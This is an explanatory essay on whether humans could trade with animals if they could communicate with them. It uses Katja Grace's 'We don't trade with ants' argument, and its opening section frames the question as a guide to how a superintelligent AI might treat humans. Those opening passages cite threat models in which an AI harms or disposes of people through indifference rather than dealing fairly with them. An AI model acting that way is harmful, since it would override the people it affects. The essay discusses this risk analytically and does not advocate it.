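# Trade between humans and animals if we could communicate with them

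## What does it mean to say that only communication stops us trading with animals?

People keep, feed, ride and eat animals, but they generally don't trade with them. One explanation is that animals have little to offer in exchange, or that people can take whatever animals have. Another is that neither side can make the other an offer. People now debate which explanation is right in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because they often use the human treatment of animals as a guide to how a far more capable machine might treat humans. Trade here means an exchange in which each side gives or does something for what the other offers, and either side could decline.

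Katja Grace's *We don't trade with ants* (2023) starts with an exchange that she says comes up when people discuss advanced AI. One person suggests that a powerful AI might not kill us, since it could trade with us, and the other replies, "We don't trade with ants."

Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, fills in the reasoning behind the answer. Humans are so big, strong and clever next to ants that ants have nothing we want, and if they did, we could just take it. As she puts it, "Why negotiate when you can steal?" This reasoning combines two claims, that ants are worthless to us and that they are defenceless against us, and neither implies the other. A small country with a lot of oil, for example, might be defenceless even though its oil is valuable.

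*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same reasoning. It acknowledges that human groups, and even different species, have cooperated, but argues that this generally works because both sides benefit enough. It predicts an immense gap in power between people and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task), with no such mutual benefit.

### Ants in earlier warnings

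H. G. Wells compared humans to ants in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). An artilleryman in the novel says of the Martian invasion of England, "It never was a war, any more than there's war between man and ants." He says ants build their cities and have their wars and revolutions, but only until men want them out of the way.

But the artilleryman adds that people are ants the Martians can eat. He expects the Martians to cage people and breed them carefully, keep some as pets that do tricks, and perhaps train a few to hunt the rest. So in Wells's version humans have plenty to offer, and the Martians farm them anyway. The artilleryman's own plan for survival is to steal nothing, leave whenever the Martians come near, and hope to pass for "harmless vermin".

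Writers on AI have made similar comparisons with various animals. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction author, argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a machine well beyond human intellect would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The physicist Stephen Hawking returned to ants in 2015, in answers to Reddit questions reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A teacher had asked him how to talk to students about AI without evil robots, and Hawking replied that the danger is competence, not malice. He said that you probably don't step on ants out of spite, but if you were running a hydroelectric project and there was an anthill in the area to be flooded, you would flood it anyway.

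The writer Sam Harris made much the same point in a 2016 talk. In TED's text of the talk, he says that we don't hate ants and sometimes take pains not to harm them. Harris worries about what happens when the ants' presence seriously conflicts with something we want (Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*).

Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, still compares people to ants, writing that within 200 years we might seem like ants to superintelligences, which could then dispose of us easily or even by accident. Despite this comparison, Stock doesn't believe the doomsday scenarios, and according to the article's introduction, an AI would have no need to get rid of us because we are so useful.

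Hawking and Harris used ants to warn about indifference and didn't mention trade. "We don't trade with ants" takes their example and adds the claim that there is nothing to gain from dealing with ants. Grace disputes that claim.

### Grace's reply

Grace thinks the usual reasoning is broadly wrong, first because it treats trade as swapping objects of fixed value, such as a coin for an apple. If that were all trade was, anyone strong enough to rob the other party wouldn't need to trade. But people also pay for many services that don't exist until someone performs them. A drain gets cleared because one person has a blocked drain and another knows how to unblock it.

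Economists use the term "gains from trade" for the amount by which an exchange leaves both sides better off than no exchange. Suppose a household would pay up to $20 to have the ants out of its kitchen, and the colony would do just as well elsewhere if it got $2 worth of food to replace the lost crumbs. Any price between $2 and $20 would then leave both better off. If the household puts out $5 worth of honey, it gains $15 and the colony gains $3. If it puts out $12 worth, it gains $8 and the colony gains $10. The total gain is $18 in both cases, and the price only determines how the two sides divide it.

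Now suppose the household barely minds ants and would pay at most $1. Then no deal is possible, however well the two sides understand each other. Communication can let people collect a surplus only if one already exists, and none exists when the buyer's highest price is below the seller's lowest.

Grace then argues that robbery would not get us what ants have to offer. She suggests that ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase off other insects, check inside walls for leaks or smoke, and carry adhesive to cracks that are hard to reach. Almost none of this can be seized, because it doesn't exist until the ants do the work. By force, she says, we can at best kill the ants and take their dirt and the tiny mouthfuls of our food they were eating. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the same point in a formal model of people facing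 a stronger AI, where the AI "cannot take that which does not yet exist".

This seems right about ants, but partly because ants can't understand threats. Besides taking things by force, people have used whips and threats to make oxen and other people work. That works because the victim can connect the pain with what the master wants done. An ant can't make that connection, so nobody can threaten it into cleaning a pipe, for much the same reason that nobody can hire it to. A person who learned to talk to ants could use the language to do either. Grace's point that services can't be stolen is therefore strongest while nobody can talk to ants, but her argument asks us to imagine that we can.

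The wages would also have to cover the ants' upkeep, meaning the resources needed to keep them alive and able to work. Grace uses a figure of about 2 milligrams of food per ant per day, which she took from what she calls "a random website". A million ants would then need 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Foraging ants bring home more than they eat because they also feed the rest of the colony, so she raises the wage to $5 to tempt them away. She reckons the colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for that money. These figures are all rough, but they only have to show that there could be a price that people would pay and ants could live on.

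Grace's own explanation for the missing trade is the lack of communication. People have no way to describe a job to ants, or to make them understand that doing it would earn them something.

In her minimal case, we can tell the ants in the house only that if they all leave right now, we will put a plate of honey in the garden for them "and/or not slaughter them". She says that would be enough for us to gain from trade. We would avoid the trouble of killing the ants, and they would get honey, or at least keep their lives.

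That "and/or" joins two different kinds of deal, though. Leaving in return for honey is trade in the ordinary sense, as long as the colony could turn the honey down and carry on as before. Leaving in return for not being slaughtered is closer to extortion. The difference is the colony's outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses. In the $20 example, refusing meant staying in the kitchen with the crumbs, so the colony wanted at least $2 to go. If refusing means poison, the colony will leave for nothing. Both sides still do better than if the household used the poison, so there are gains of a kind, but the household keeps its whole $20 and the colony gets only its survival.

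Hawking's dam is a harder case for Grace than the kitchen is. Kitchen ants could offer to leave in a trade, but only because they are a nuisance. Ants in a valley that is about to flood don't get in the engineer's way, so the engineer would gain nothing if they left. If the engineer could speak to them, a warning would save the colony, and a decent person would give one, but it would be a kindness rather than a trade.

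Grace also considers the objection that being unable to communicate may be just one more way of being useless, in which case the treatment of ants is a good guide to how the powerful treat the useless. She partly accepts this. But she thinks a creature nobody can talk to is probably more useless than one that merely lacks skills, since even an unskilled creature can sometimes help by moving aside instead of having to be killed. Ants would then be an extreme case, and lessons from extreme cases may not apply well to others. This reply shows that ants are a poor stand-in for creatures that can talk, but it leaves open how well those creatures would do.

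### Things that look like trade

Many dealings with animals benefit both sides without being trade, and they are easily mistaken for it. Mutualism is a relation between two species from which both benefit, whether or not either intends it. For example, some ants guard aphids, move them between feeding places, and live partly on the honeydew the aphids produce. Both insects benefit, but this isn't trade because, as far as anyone can tell, the ants don't make the aphids an offer.

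Conditioning is changing an animal's behaviour by rewarding or punishing it, without any agreement. Giving a dog a biscuit for sitting looks a lot like trade, but it works differently when the owner wants something new. A trading partner who understands an offer can act on it the first time, before any reward has arrived, whereas a dog that has only been conditioned needs some experience of the new arrangement first. The household in Grace's example doesn't have weeks to spend teaching a colony about honey.

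Coerced use is different again, because people take an animal's work, eggs or milk and the animal has no real way to refuse. An ox in a yoke is fed and protected from wolves, and it may even live longer than it would have in the wild. But mutual benefit doesn't make this arrangement trade, because the ox can't say no and walk off.

These boundaries are blurry in practice. A cat that gets a treat for staying off the table might be keeping its side of a bargain or might just have learned where treats come from, and its owner would have trouble telling which. But we still need to draw a line somewhere between trade and other exchanges. If every fed dog counts as a trading partner, people already trade with animals all the time and there is no missing trade to explain. Ants would fall so far short of a definition that required something like a signed contract that a shared language would hardly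 matter.

### Three claims in one argument

A reader could take any of the following from Grace's essay:

1. Animals have something to offer that people would pay for.
2. Lack of communication is the main thing stopping that trade.
3. This barrier is absent between people and AI.

One can believe some of these claims and not others. For example, Wells's Martians wanted something humans had, but they would have kept the humans in cages even if the two species could talk.

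The claim about communication is the least clear, because it depends on how much the word covers. Grace herself says that the problem might be more than a language barrier, since ants may lack the concepts, or the memory to keep a commitment made five minutes earlier. If "communication" includes all of that, it is hard to see how the claim could be false, but it is also not very informative, since a creature with human concepts, a human memory and a working language is close to being a person. If the word just means a shared signal, the claim is much bolder, and it can be tested, because people have learned to signal to some animals.

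Chatbots already hold conversations with people, so the claim that AI can communicate with us is well supported. That may not be much comfort, because being able to make an offer doesn't give anyone a reason to make one. Grace accepts that people may at some point be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us.

Each claim therefore needs to be tested separately. It makes sense to start with what animals could do for people and how much that work would be worth, because if it would be worth very little, the inability to communicate isn't preventing much trade.

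## What could animals do that people would pay for?

### Checking the cafeteria estimate

Grace works out a full price for only one job, keeping a cafeteria floor clean, which a million ants would do for $5 a day. She bases her estimate of how much they could clean on meat ants, an Australian species that strips dead animals to the bone. A colony takes "weeks" to clear a carcass. Assuming three weeks and a 1.5 kilogram animal (a bandicoot), she gets about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the cafeteria floor collects less in a day than one torn-up bread roll, or about 50 grams. So the colony can keep up, and $5 a day looks cheap when light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the US.

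These numbers can't all describe the same colony. A million ants that eat 2 kilograms a day would finish a 1.5 kilogram carcass in 18 hours. If they took three weeks to eat it and had no other food, nearly all of them would starve. Grace has taken the wage bill from a huge colony and the work rate from a much smaller one, or from one that was mostly eating something else.

One obvious fix is to keep the 70 grams a day and shrink the colony. At 2 milligrams per ant, 70 grams feeds 35,000 ants, which is a realistic number because meat ant colonies range from about 11,000 ants to somewhat over 300,000. Grace pays $5 for every 2 kilograms of upkeep, so this colony would cost about 18 cents a day. Another obvious fix is to keep the million ants and the $5. The ants would then have to gather at least 2 kilograms a day to live, which is the crumbs of 40 cafeterias, at 12.5 cents each. Either way,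 the ants are roughly 30 to 40 times cheaper than Grace thought, so her mistake weakens her own argument.

Even 18 cents may be too much, because the crumbs are food, and ants already come to cafeterias to eat them. Fifty grams of bread would feed 25,000 ants, so the crumbs would cover most of the wage.

These estimates are rough. Crumbs are scattered under dozens of chairs rather than heaped in one place like a carcass, and ants have no use for mud or spilled coffee. But even if the wage should be ten times higher, it would still be less than $2.

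Supervision matters much more. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to sweep the floor, which costs $8.75 at Grace's hourly rate. Ants at $5 save $3.75, which buys a little over six minutes of somebody's time. If a manager spends seven minutes a day showing the ants where to go and checking the corners, the saving is gone. Ants at 18 cents allow nearly 15 minutes of managing, but that is about as long as the sweeping takes. So the ants' wage hardly matters compared with whether managing them takes less time than doing the job. A colony that understood "every night at ten, and stay out of the kitchen" would need almost no managing. Without language, someone would have to lure the ants in with sugar and chase them out again before breakfast, which would probably take longer than sweeping.

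Grace chose the cafeteria as a job where ants have little advantage over people, and she expects them to do better inside pipes or on the outsides of skyscrapers. The same calculation supports this. If a job costs $500 when people do it, ants are worth using as long as they need less than about 14 hours of supervision.

### Ants in orchards

Farmers already use ants to control pests. *A historical review of research on the weaver ant Oecophylla* (Van Mele, 2008) dates the first written record of this to 304 AD. Weaver ants live in tropical trees, where they make nests by binding leaves together with silk, and they attack most insects they meet. According to Van Mele, people in China and northern Burma collected the nests and sold them to citrus growers, who built bamboo bridges so that the ants could walk from tree to tree. People have therefore long paid for the work of ants, although the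 money goes to the person who collects the nest.

*Weaver Ants Provide Ecosystem Services to Tropical Tree Crops* (Thurman, Northfield and Snyder, 2019) collects experiments that compared trees with weaver ants to trees without them. Yields were higher with ants in 12 of 13 comparisons. The average gain was 56% for cashew, 50% for coconut, 30% for mango, 16% for citrus and 8% for cacao. These averages are uncertain because the citrus figure comes from a single study and three of the others come from two studies each.

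*The effects of ants on pest control* (Anjos, Tena and colleagues, 2022) reviews 52 studies of ants of all kinds on 17 crops. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between plants with and without ants divided by how much the plants vary anyway. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What the studies measured | Effect of ants (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
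|---|---|---|
| Crop yield | +0.32 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Damage to plants | −0.63 | −1.09 to −0.16 |
| Pests that produce honeydew | +0.60 | 0.21 to 0.99 |
| Other pests | −0.52 | −1.03 to −0.005 |
| Natural enemies of pests | −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.06 |

The two rows for pests show opposite effects. Ants guard aphids, mealybugs and other sap-sucking insects for their honeydew, so those pests become more numerous. Ants eat most other pests, which reduces their numbers. Anjos and colleagues found no significant effect on pests overall.

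The yield result comes from only ten studies and depends on removing 11 outlying results. The benefit appeared in shaded crops, where many kinds of plants grow together (0.68), but not in monocultures (0.10, with an interval that includes zero), so a farmer who grows only orange trees shouldn't expect much benefit.

Ants also get in the way of other insects that help the farmer. In the cage experiments of *At Lunch with a Killer*, one species of fruit fly laid four times as many eggs in mangoes when there were no weaver ants. But the ants also disturbed the tiny wasps that lay their eggs in the flies' young. One wasp species parasitised 54% of its hosts without ants and about 17% with them.

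The most useful trial for growers, who care about money, took place in Tanzania. *Partial Budgeting Analysis of Different Strategies for Management of Insect Pests* (William, Hella and colleagues, 2015) compared chemical sprays, weaver ants, weaver ants with extra food, and no insect control, on 72 trees each. Ants and chemicals gave similar yields, both higher than with no control, but ants cost less. Over two seasons, cashew trees with unfed ants earned 112% more than sprayed trees after costs, and mango trees earned 63% more.

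Part of that lead comes from price. Growers could get an organic premium for cashews from the ant trees, but the mango premium was hypothetical. There was no organic mango market yet, only cooperatives that hoped to sell for 1,100 shillings a fruit instead of 880. At the ordinary price, revenue from the ant trees would fall by a fifth, and their lead over sprayed trees in the second season would shrink from 33% to 6% at best. Their lead in the first season would still be large, because the sprayed mangoes earned almost nothing.

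Other evidence suggests that ants are usually cheaper than chemicals but no more effective. Van Mele reports that Vietnamese citrus farmers who looked after weaver ants spent half as much on agrochemicals as those without ants, and got similar yields. In an Australian cashew trial, yields were 49% higher and net income 71% higher with ants than with chemicals. But Joachim Offenberg, an ecologist who reviewed more than 70 studies, calls such results "rare cases" in Aarhus University's *Ants are as effective as pesticides*. According to *Ecosystem Services from Edible Insects in Agricultural Systems*, chemicals often give higher yields than ants.

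In the Tanzanian trial, the researchers also tried something close to paying the ants. They gave some colonies sugar solution and fish eight times a season. These colonies did not protect the trees significantly better than the unfed ones, so William and colleagues recommend not feeding the ants. The ants hunt pests for food, so the grower benefits even without feeding them.

We can roughly check whether growers could afford Grace's wages. Compared with no pest control, unfed ants added 3,918 shillings per mango tree in the first season and 39,118 in the second. Each colony covered nine trees, so at the exchange rates of the time, a colony was worth about $20 to the grower in the bad year and $220 in the good one. A weaver ant colony can have over 100,000 members, and on Grace's scale 100,000 ants earn 50 cents a day. That is about $180 a year, or $60 for a four-month season. A grower who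 paid even the seasonal wage would have lost money in the bad year and done well in the good one. So there seems to be some room for a deal, but not much, and growers currently keep all of the gain.

Weaver ants are cheap, but *Harnessing weaver ants for sustainable pest management in agriculture* (Olotu, 2026) finds that the returns, though positive, are generally too small to persuade many growers to use them. The ants attack fruit pickers and protect sap-sucking pests. Moving a colony takes time and skill because someone has to find the one nest with the egg-laying queen in it. Talking with the ants would help with most of these problems. A colony could point out the queen's nest and agree to leave the pickers alone.

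### Pollination, and the price of one more hive

Growers already pay for bees to pollinate their crops. They rent hives from beekeepers while the crops are in flower, and in recent seasons California almond growers have paid around $200 a hive. The rent goes to the beekeeper, who houses the bees and sells their honey. Estimates of the value of animal pollination to world agriculture run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

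A number like that measures the total value of the bees' work, but the price of a hive depends on how much one more hive would add. A large gap between the two doesn't by itself show that people are underpaying the bees. In an orchard that produces almost nothing without bees, the first hive might add $5,000 worth of nuts, the second $2,000, the third $600, and the fourth only $150, because by then bees have visited nearly every flower. If each hive rents for $200, the grower takes three, paying $600 for bees that add $7,600 to the crop.

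The grower doesn't pay $5,000 for the first hive because hives are interchangeable. If one beekeeper asked for $5,000, another would offer a hive for $200. The rent therefore depends on what one more hive would add and what it costs a beekeeper to supply it. The big global estimates are closer to measuring what would be lost if all pollinators disappeared at once, a choice no grower faces.

Wild insects push the price of pollination down further because they do it for free. *Weeds Enhance Pollinator Diversity and Fruit Yield in Mango* describes a row of 30 mango trees where weeds were left in place to attract more pollinators. The extra fruit was worth $908 to $1,210, or about $30 to $40 a tree, and the weeds cost nothing. The weedy trees were all in one row, so differences in sunlight or neighbouring land may explain some of the gain.

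If bee colonies could negotiate, each would probably earn about the current rent, minus the cost of whatever the beekeeper does for it. To earn close to the $7,600, all the colonies would have to bargain together and threaten to stop working. The same is true of any animal whose work is valuable but could easily be done by another.

### Smelling things for people

Many animals are better than people at detecting smells. The charity APOPO trains African giant pouched rats to sniff out the explosive in buried landmines and to detect tuberculosis in samples that patients have coughed up. The rats are too light to set off the mines, and they ignore the scrap metal that triggers metal detectors. Training a rat takes most of a year, and APOPO rewards the rats mostly with bits of banana and peanut.

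Dogs can take longer to train. *Pancreatic Cancer and Detection Methods* reports that training a cancer-sniffing dog takes up to 16 months, and some dogs never pass. Those that pass can be very accurate. In one commercial test, four dogs smelled blood serum from lung cancer patients and healthy people. They correctly identified 96.6% of the cancer samples (the sensitivity) and 97.5% of the healthy samples (the specificity). These figures exclude a fifth dog, which was described as "unmotivated".

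Accuracy this high is less useful in practice than it sounds, because most people who take a screening test are healthy. Suppose 10,000 people take this one and 100 of them have lung cancer. The dogs would catch about 97 of the 100 but also flag about 248 of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 28% of the people they flagged would have cancer. The test could still be useful if a doctor followed up each positive result with a scan, but it would be much less valuable than a diagnosis.

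The samples are also often small. *Proof of concept for the use of trained sniffer dogs* reports sensitivity and specificity of 95 to 100% for bone cancer cells grown in the lab, but these results came from one dog, after a second failed the training. The saliva test that followed involved only two patients.

Ants need much less training. *Volatile Organic Compounds in Biological Matrices as a Sensitive Weapon* describes an experiment in which ants had three training rounds, with a sugar reward next to the smell of ovarian cancer cells. Ants may also remember what they learn. *Ants learn fast and do not forget* reports that a common species quickly learned two flower scents and did not forget them, whereas trained honeybees stop responding once the sugar stops, according to *Invasive Ant Detection*. But telling cancer cells from the liquid they grow in is much easier than finding one sick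 person among a hundred healthy ones, so it's too early to say how much a hospital would pay for an ant.

Training time gives some idea of what a shared language would be worth. An hour of a trainer's time every working day for 16 months costs about $12,000, at the $35 an hour that Grace allows for cleaning. If half the dogs fail, each successful dog costs $24,000 to train. A trainer who could talk to dogs would explain the job in a minute and ask which dogs were interested. The dogs would still need practice with the smell, as people do with wine, so a shared language would save only part of the money.

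### Paying animals to do no harm

Animals could also offer to stop doing things that harm people, and some of those offers would be worth far more than services such as cleaning. The most striking example is mosquitoes, which carry malaria, a disease that kills around 600,000 people a year. If mosquitoes could agree to stop biting people in exchange for cattle blood from slaughterhouses, it would make sense for people to accept. A female mosquito takes only a few thousandths of a millilitre of blood at a meal, so a litre could replace a few hundred thousand bites.

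The price might not stay that low. Female mosquitoes use blood to make eggs, so feeding them would probably mean more mosquitoes to feed next month. People paying to avoid harm would have to pay every animal that could cause it, whereas people paying for work could hire only as many ants as they needed. And if a household paid one ant colony to leave its kitchen, a second might move in, since the crumbs would still be there.

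The cost of the alternatives also limits what people would offer an animal. An elephant can ruin a family's maize in a night, and the family would gladly give it some fodder to prevent that. But if a fence or a night watchman would protect the maize for less than the maize is worth, the family won't offer the elephant more than that protection costs. A household that would pay $20 to be rid of its ants would offer only about $6 if a $6 box of ant bait did the same job, plus whatever it was worth to them not to kill anything. So the damage an animal could do is often a poor guide to what it could charge.

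In a Thai mango orchard, weaver ants protected a leafhopper, a sap-sucking insect that feeds them honeydew. Thurman and colleagues report that the leafhoppers wiped out the crop. William and colleagues put the change in net benefit at minus 125% compared with chemical spraying, which means the orchard lost all the profit it would have made with chemicals and a quarter as much again. A grower probably wouldn't have paid the ants that much to leave the leafhoppers alone, because a grower who saw the loss coming could have gone back to spraying. It would make sense to offer the ants at most what they save the grower compared with using chemicals.

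### Which of these services need a conversation?

| Service | How people get it now | What a shared language would add |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting orchard pests | Growers move nests into their trees | Ants that spare the pickers and don't guard sap-suckers |
| Pollination | Beekeepers bring hives, and wild insects come anyway | Directions to the trees that need it most |
| Smelling mines and diseases | Trainers spend months rewarding animals | Shorter training, and new targets on request |
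| Clearing up crumbs | Ants come unasked, often at bad times | A timetable, and limits on where they go |
| Clearing pipes, mending cracks, digging a channel for a cable | People do it themselves | Nearly the whole service |
| Leaving kitchens, crops and people alone | People use poison, fences and nets | Nearly the whole service |

People can already get work from animals without talking to them when an animal's appetite takes it to the right place, as with a bee in an almond orchard, or when a task comes up often enough to justify months of training, as with a rat that detects landmines. They can't get animals to do one-off jobs, such as sealing a particular crack behind a wall, because a plumber would finish before anyone could train the animals. They also can't get an animal to give up something it wants in return for a promise of something better.

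Grace's claim about communication therefore applies well to odd jobs and avoiding harm, but less well to pest control and pollination, which insects have provided to farmers for centuries without language. Language would improve these services, but it could also make them more expensive. Ants that could talk might ask for the fish, whereas the Tanzanian growers did best by giving theirs nothing.

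## Do people and wild animals already exchange things?

Wild animals that work with people are a better test of whether people can trade with animals than rented bees or mine-sniffing rats, because they can leave whenever they like and have no owner to collect the pay. There are few such animals, but biologists have watched some closely enough to tell who signals to whom, who gets what, and what happens when one side doesn't deliver.

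### Honeyguides

The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax. It is very good at finding wild bees' nests, but the nests are usually inside trees and the bees can sting it to death. People can smoke the bees out and chop the tree open, but they are much worse at finding the nests. So in parts of Africa the birds lead people to the bees, and the people break in, take the honey and leave at least some of the wax.

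Lloyd-Jones (2024), in *Cooperation, ecology and behaviour in the honeyguide-human mutualism*, describes how honeyguides lead people to honey around a village in northern Mozambique, where Yao people hunt it to eat and sell. The hunters walk a few kilometres out and make a loud trill followed by a grunt, usually written "brrr-hmm". If a honeyguide is interested, it comes close, chatters at them and flies from tree to tree. The hunters follow and keep calling, more quietly, about seven times a minute. Near the nest, the bird usually switches to a different call and then goes silent, and the hunters search the trees around it. On average across 41 recorded hunts, this took 26 minutes and the lead hunter called 177 times.

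The hunters then raise a smoking bundle of sticks and leaves to the nest, fell the tree and cut out the comb. Many gather leftover wax and put it on a bed of fresh leaves for the bird, according to *One good turn* (Spottiswoode, 2017).

Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate* reports that the Yao found at least one bees' nest on 73 of 97 hunts led by honeyguides, and that the birds helped find nearly three-quarters of the 149 nests the Yao found during the study.

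The birds might come to any human noise, so the biologist Claire Spottiswoode and two colleagues tested whether the call itself matters. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, published in 2016, describes their experiment. Spottiswoode and two Yao hunters went on 72 searches of 15 minutes each, walking without talking while a speaker played a recording every seven seconds at a constant volume. The recording was either a hunter's "brrr-hmm", a hunter saying his own name or a word such as "honeyguide", or the sound of a dove. Compared with the other sounds, the "brrr-hmm" raised the chance that a bird would guide them from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest from 17% to 54%.

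The second increase is larger than the first. About half of the searches that attracted a guide ended at a nest with the control sounds, compared with about four-fifths with the "brrr-hmm", so the call may also make a bird more likely to keep guiding once it has started. But only 30 of the 72 searches attracted a bird, so this difference could easily be chance.

In 2023 Spottiswoode and Wood tested whether honeyguides learn the call of the people they live with (*Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*). The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, attract honeyguides with a melodic whistle instead of a trill. The researchers played both calls in both places, along with recordings of hunters shouting their own names.

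| Sound played | Searches with a guide, Tanzania (Hadza area) | Searches with a guide, Mozambique (Yao area) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Hunter's name | 26.1% | 50% |

In both places the local call worked best, and the foreign one did no better than a shouted name. The researchers measured how far each sound carried in each landscape and found no advantage for the local call, so the birds most likely learned to respond to it. The result is clearer in Tanzania than in Mozambique, where a shouted name attracted a bird half the time and the gap between that and the local call could be chance (p = 0.097). Spottiswoode and Wood suggest that nearly everyone in the Mozambican reserve may want honey, so any human voice is a fairly good sign of a honey hunter. In Tanzania, by contrast, the Hadza share their hills with herders who buy honey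 instead of hunting for it.

The calls stay the same for generations because neither hunter nor bird gains by switching alone. Both eat if they use the same signal, but otherwise they have to find food without each other's help. Hadza hunters find about 3.3 nests an hour with a bird and 0.5 without. From these rates, Spottiswoode and Wood estimate that a hunter in Hadza country would find 2.8 nests an hour by whistling and 1.2 by using the Yao call.

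### Do people repay the bird?

The Yao exchange things with honeyguides, birds that lead people to bees' nests, but the Hadza apparently try not to. *One good turn* describes hunters who make a point of respecting the bird. *Mutualism and Manipulation in Hadza-Honeyguide Interactions* reports that the Hadza hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep the bird hungry so that it would guide them again. They did this even though honeyguides increased their rate of finding nests by 560% and helped them get 8 to 10% of their diet.

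The Hadza are lowering the bird's outside option, in this report's terms. A honeyguide can live on insects, but one that has just filled up on wax has less reason to spend the next half hour leading someone through the bush. The evidence is about what the Hadza intend, so it doesn't show whether the practice works, but the practice doesn't seem to backfire.

The newest evidence comes from Eswatini, in southern Africa, where honey hunting is mostly a pastime of boys who herd cattle. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 77 people who hunt with honeyguides, and all of them said they reward the bird. Over half said they do it so that the bird will guide them again, and 45% said it was to return the favour. Four admitted they had sometimes hidden the wax, one of them to punish a bird for guiding badly.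 These accounts are self-reported, and the researchers couldn't check them because no bird guided them to a nest on the one hunt they joined.

When asked what would happen if they left the bird no wax, 57 of the 77 Eswatini hunters said it would lead them to something harmful, usually a snake.

If honeyguides led people to dangerous animals as punishment for not leaving them wax, they would be enforcing a bargain. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) confirms that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to other animals. In 2018, 4 of 108 guided hunts in the Mozambican study area ended at an animal, one each at a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead bushbaby. The birds behaved just as they do at a bees' nest. The study found no significant effect of people nearby having failed to harvest nests, and so left birds without wax, in the week before.

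That test is very weak because it covers only eleven hunts, which probably involved several different birds. Before the four hunts that ended at other animals, people had harvested an average of 31% of the nearby bees' nests that birds had recently shown them. Before the seven hunts that ended at bees, the average was 57%. The difference is in the direction we would expect if the birds were punishing people.

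The better argument against punishment is that a bird would have to recognise the person who cheated it, meet that person again, and change how they behave. But each hunter ranges over more than 800 square kilometres and deals with many different birds. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues think the birds instead misremember where the bees were.

Camera traps show that several honeyguides usually turn up to eat the wax, so most of the birds that eat it did none of the guiding. Leaving wax mainly helps to keep the birds interested in people, which benefits every hunter in the area, including those who leave none. The fear of snakes, whether or not it's justified, encourages hunters to leave some anyway. Two of the Eswatini hunters suspected that elders tell boys the snake story to make sure they do.

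### Is it trade?

The bird and the hunter can both decline, and each gets something it could hardly have got alone. The bird also works first and gets its reward afterwards, which in human business usually requires some trust.

But a honeyguide takes less of a risk than it seems to, because it's hard to get honey out of a tree without exposing wax. Lloyd-Jones points out that even people who leave no reward have smoked out the bees and opened the nest, so the bird can probably pick up scraps. The bigger risk for the bird is that the hunters don't harvest at all, because the tree is too big or the nest has too little honey. The bird then gets nothing and may lead them to another nest. Sometimes the hunters are the ones who get nothing, because the nest they open has plenty of wax but no honey. Both sides gained in more than half of 1,474 recorded interactions.

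The guiding is also partly inborn. Honeyguides hatch in the nests of other species, so their parents can't teach them, yet they try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest. A bird that has never received any wax can't be guiding people because of an offer. With experience, the habit strengthens or weakens, and the bird learns which calls to answer.

The Yao version therefore comes close to trade, at least on the human side. All 21 Yao hunters whom Lloyd-Jones and colleagues asked said they leave wax to keep the birds guiding, which is how someone would describe paying a wage. But the bird shows no sign of caring how much wax it gets. If it never refuses to guide people who leave little, it isn't really setting a price, and the Hadza seem to have noticed this.

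### Dolphins and net fishers

At Laguna, in southern Brazil, fishers with throwing nets stand in a line in murky water and wait for wild bottlenose dolphins to drive schools of mullet towards the shore. *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* lists the cues that show fishers where the fish are, including sudden dives with an arched back and slaps of the head or tail. When the fishers see a cue, they cast their nets, which break up the school and make single fish easier for the dolphins to catch.

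The main study is *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism* (Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge, 2023). According to a later review, *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, the study found that when fishers and dolphins act in synchrony, fishers are 17 times more likely to catch mullet and dolphins are nearly three times more likely to succeed.

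These effects are huge, but nobody randomized the timing of the nets as Spottiswoode had randomized her recordings. A dolphin gives a cue when there are fish in front of it, so a net thrown at that moment would catch plenty of fish even if the dolphin did nothing more. This hardly matters to the fishers, since the service they want is knowing where the fish are, but it makes it harder to say how much the nets help the dolphins.

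Cantor and colleagues also found that dolphins that fish with people survive at a rate about 13% higher than those that don't. The cooperative dolphins spend less time in places where other fishers set illegal nets, which drown dolphins by accident, and this may explain the difference rather than the extra fish. So a dolphin that stops working with the net-casters not only has to hunt alone but also faces more danger from nets set by other people.

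If the fishers miss the cue, the dolphins have to catch the mullet by themselves, and if the dolphins don't come, the fishers throw their nets with little idea where the fish are. Neither side owes the other anything afterwards. The fishers have rules only among themselves. Spots in the water go to whoever comes first, and a fisher who catches fish with a dolphin's help has to make way if others are waiting. *Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins* also notes that fishers know which dolphins are "good" ones, so a dolphin can have a reputation.

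Fishing with dolphins is a weaker candidate for trade than the honeyguides, because neither side hands anything over. Both are after the same fish, and each does better by acting at the right moment. A dolphin's tail slap might be a message to the fishers, or it might just be part of how dolphins hunt, which the fishers have learned to recognize. Fishers may also signal to dolphins. Pliny the Elder wrote nearly 2,000 years ago that dolphins answered fishermen's calls, but Science News reported in 2016 that it was still unclear whether they respond to specific calls.

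The arrangement may not last. Mullet are getting scarcer, and simulations by Cantor and colleagues predict that the practice will disappear if this continues and the two sides act together less often. Bringing back the mullet would be very hard. Cantor and colleagues suggest removing the illegal nets and giving fishers a reason to keep working with the dolphins. Scientific American's *A Famed Dolphin-Human Fishing Partnership Is in Danger of Disappearing* reports that similar partnerships elsewhere have mostly ended or are in decline.

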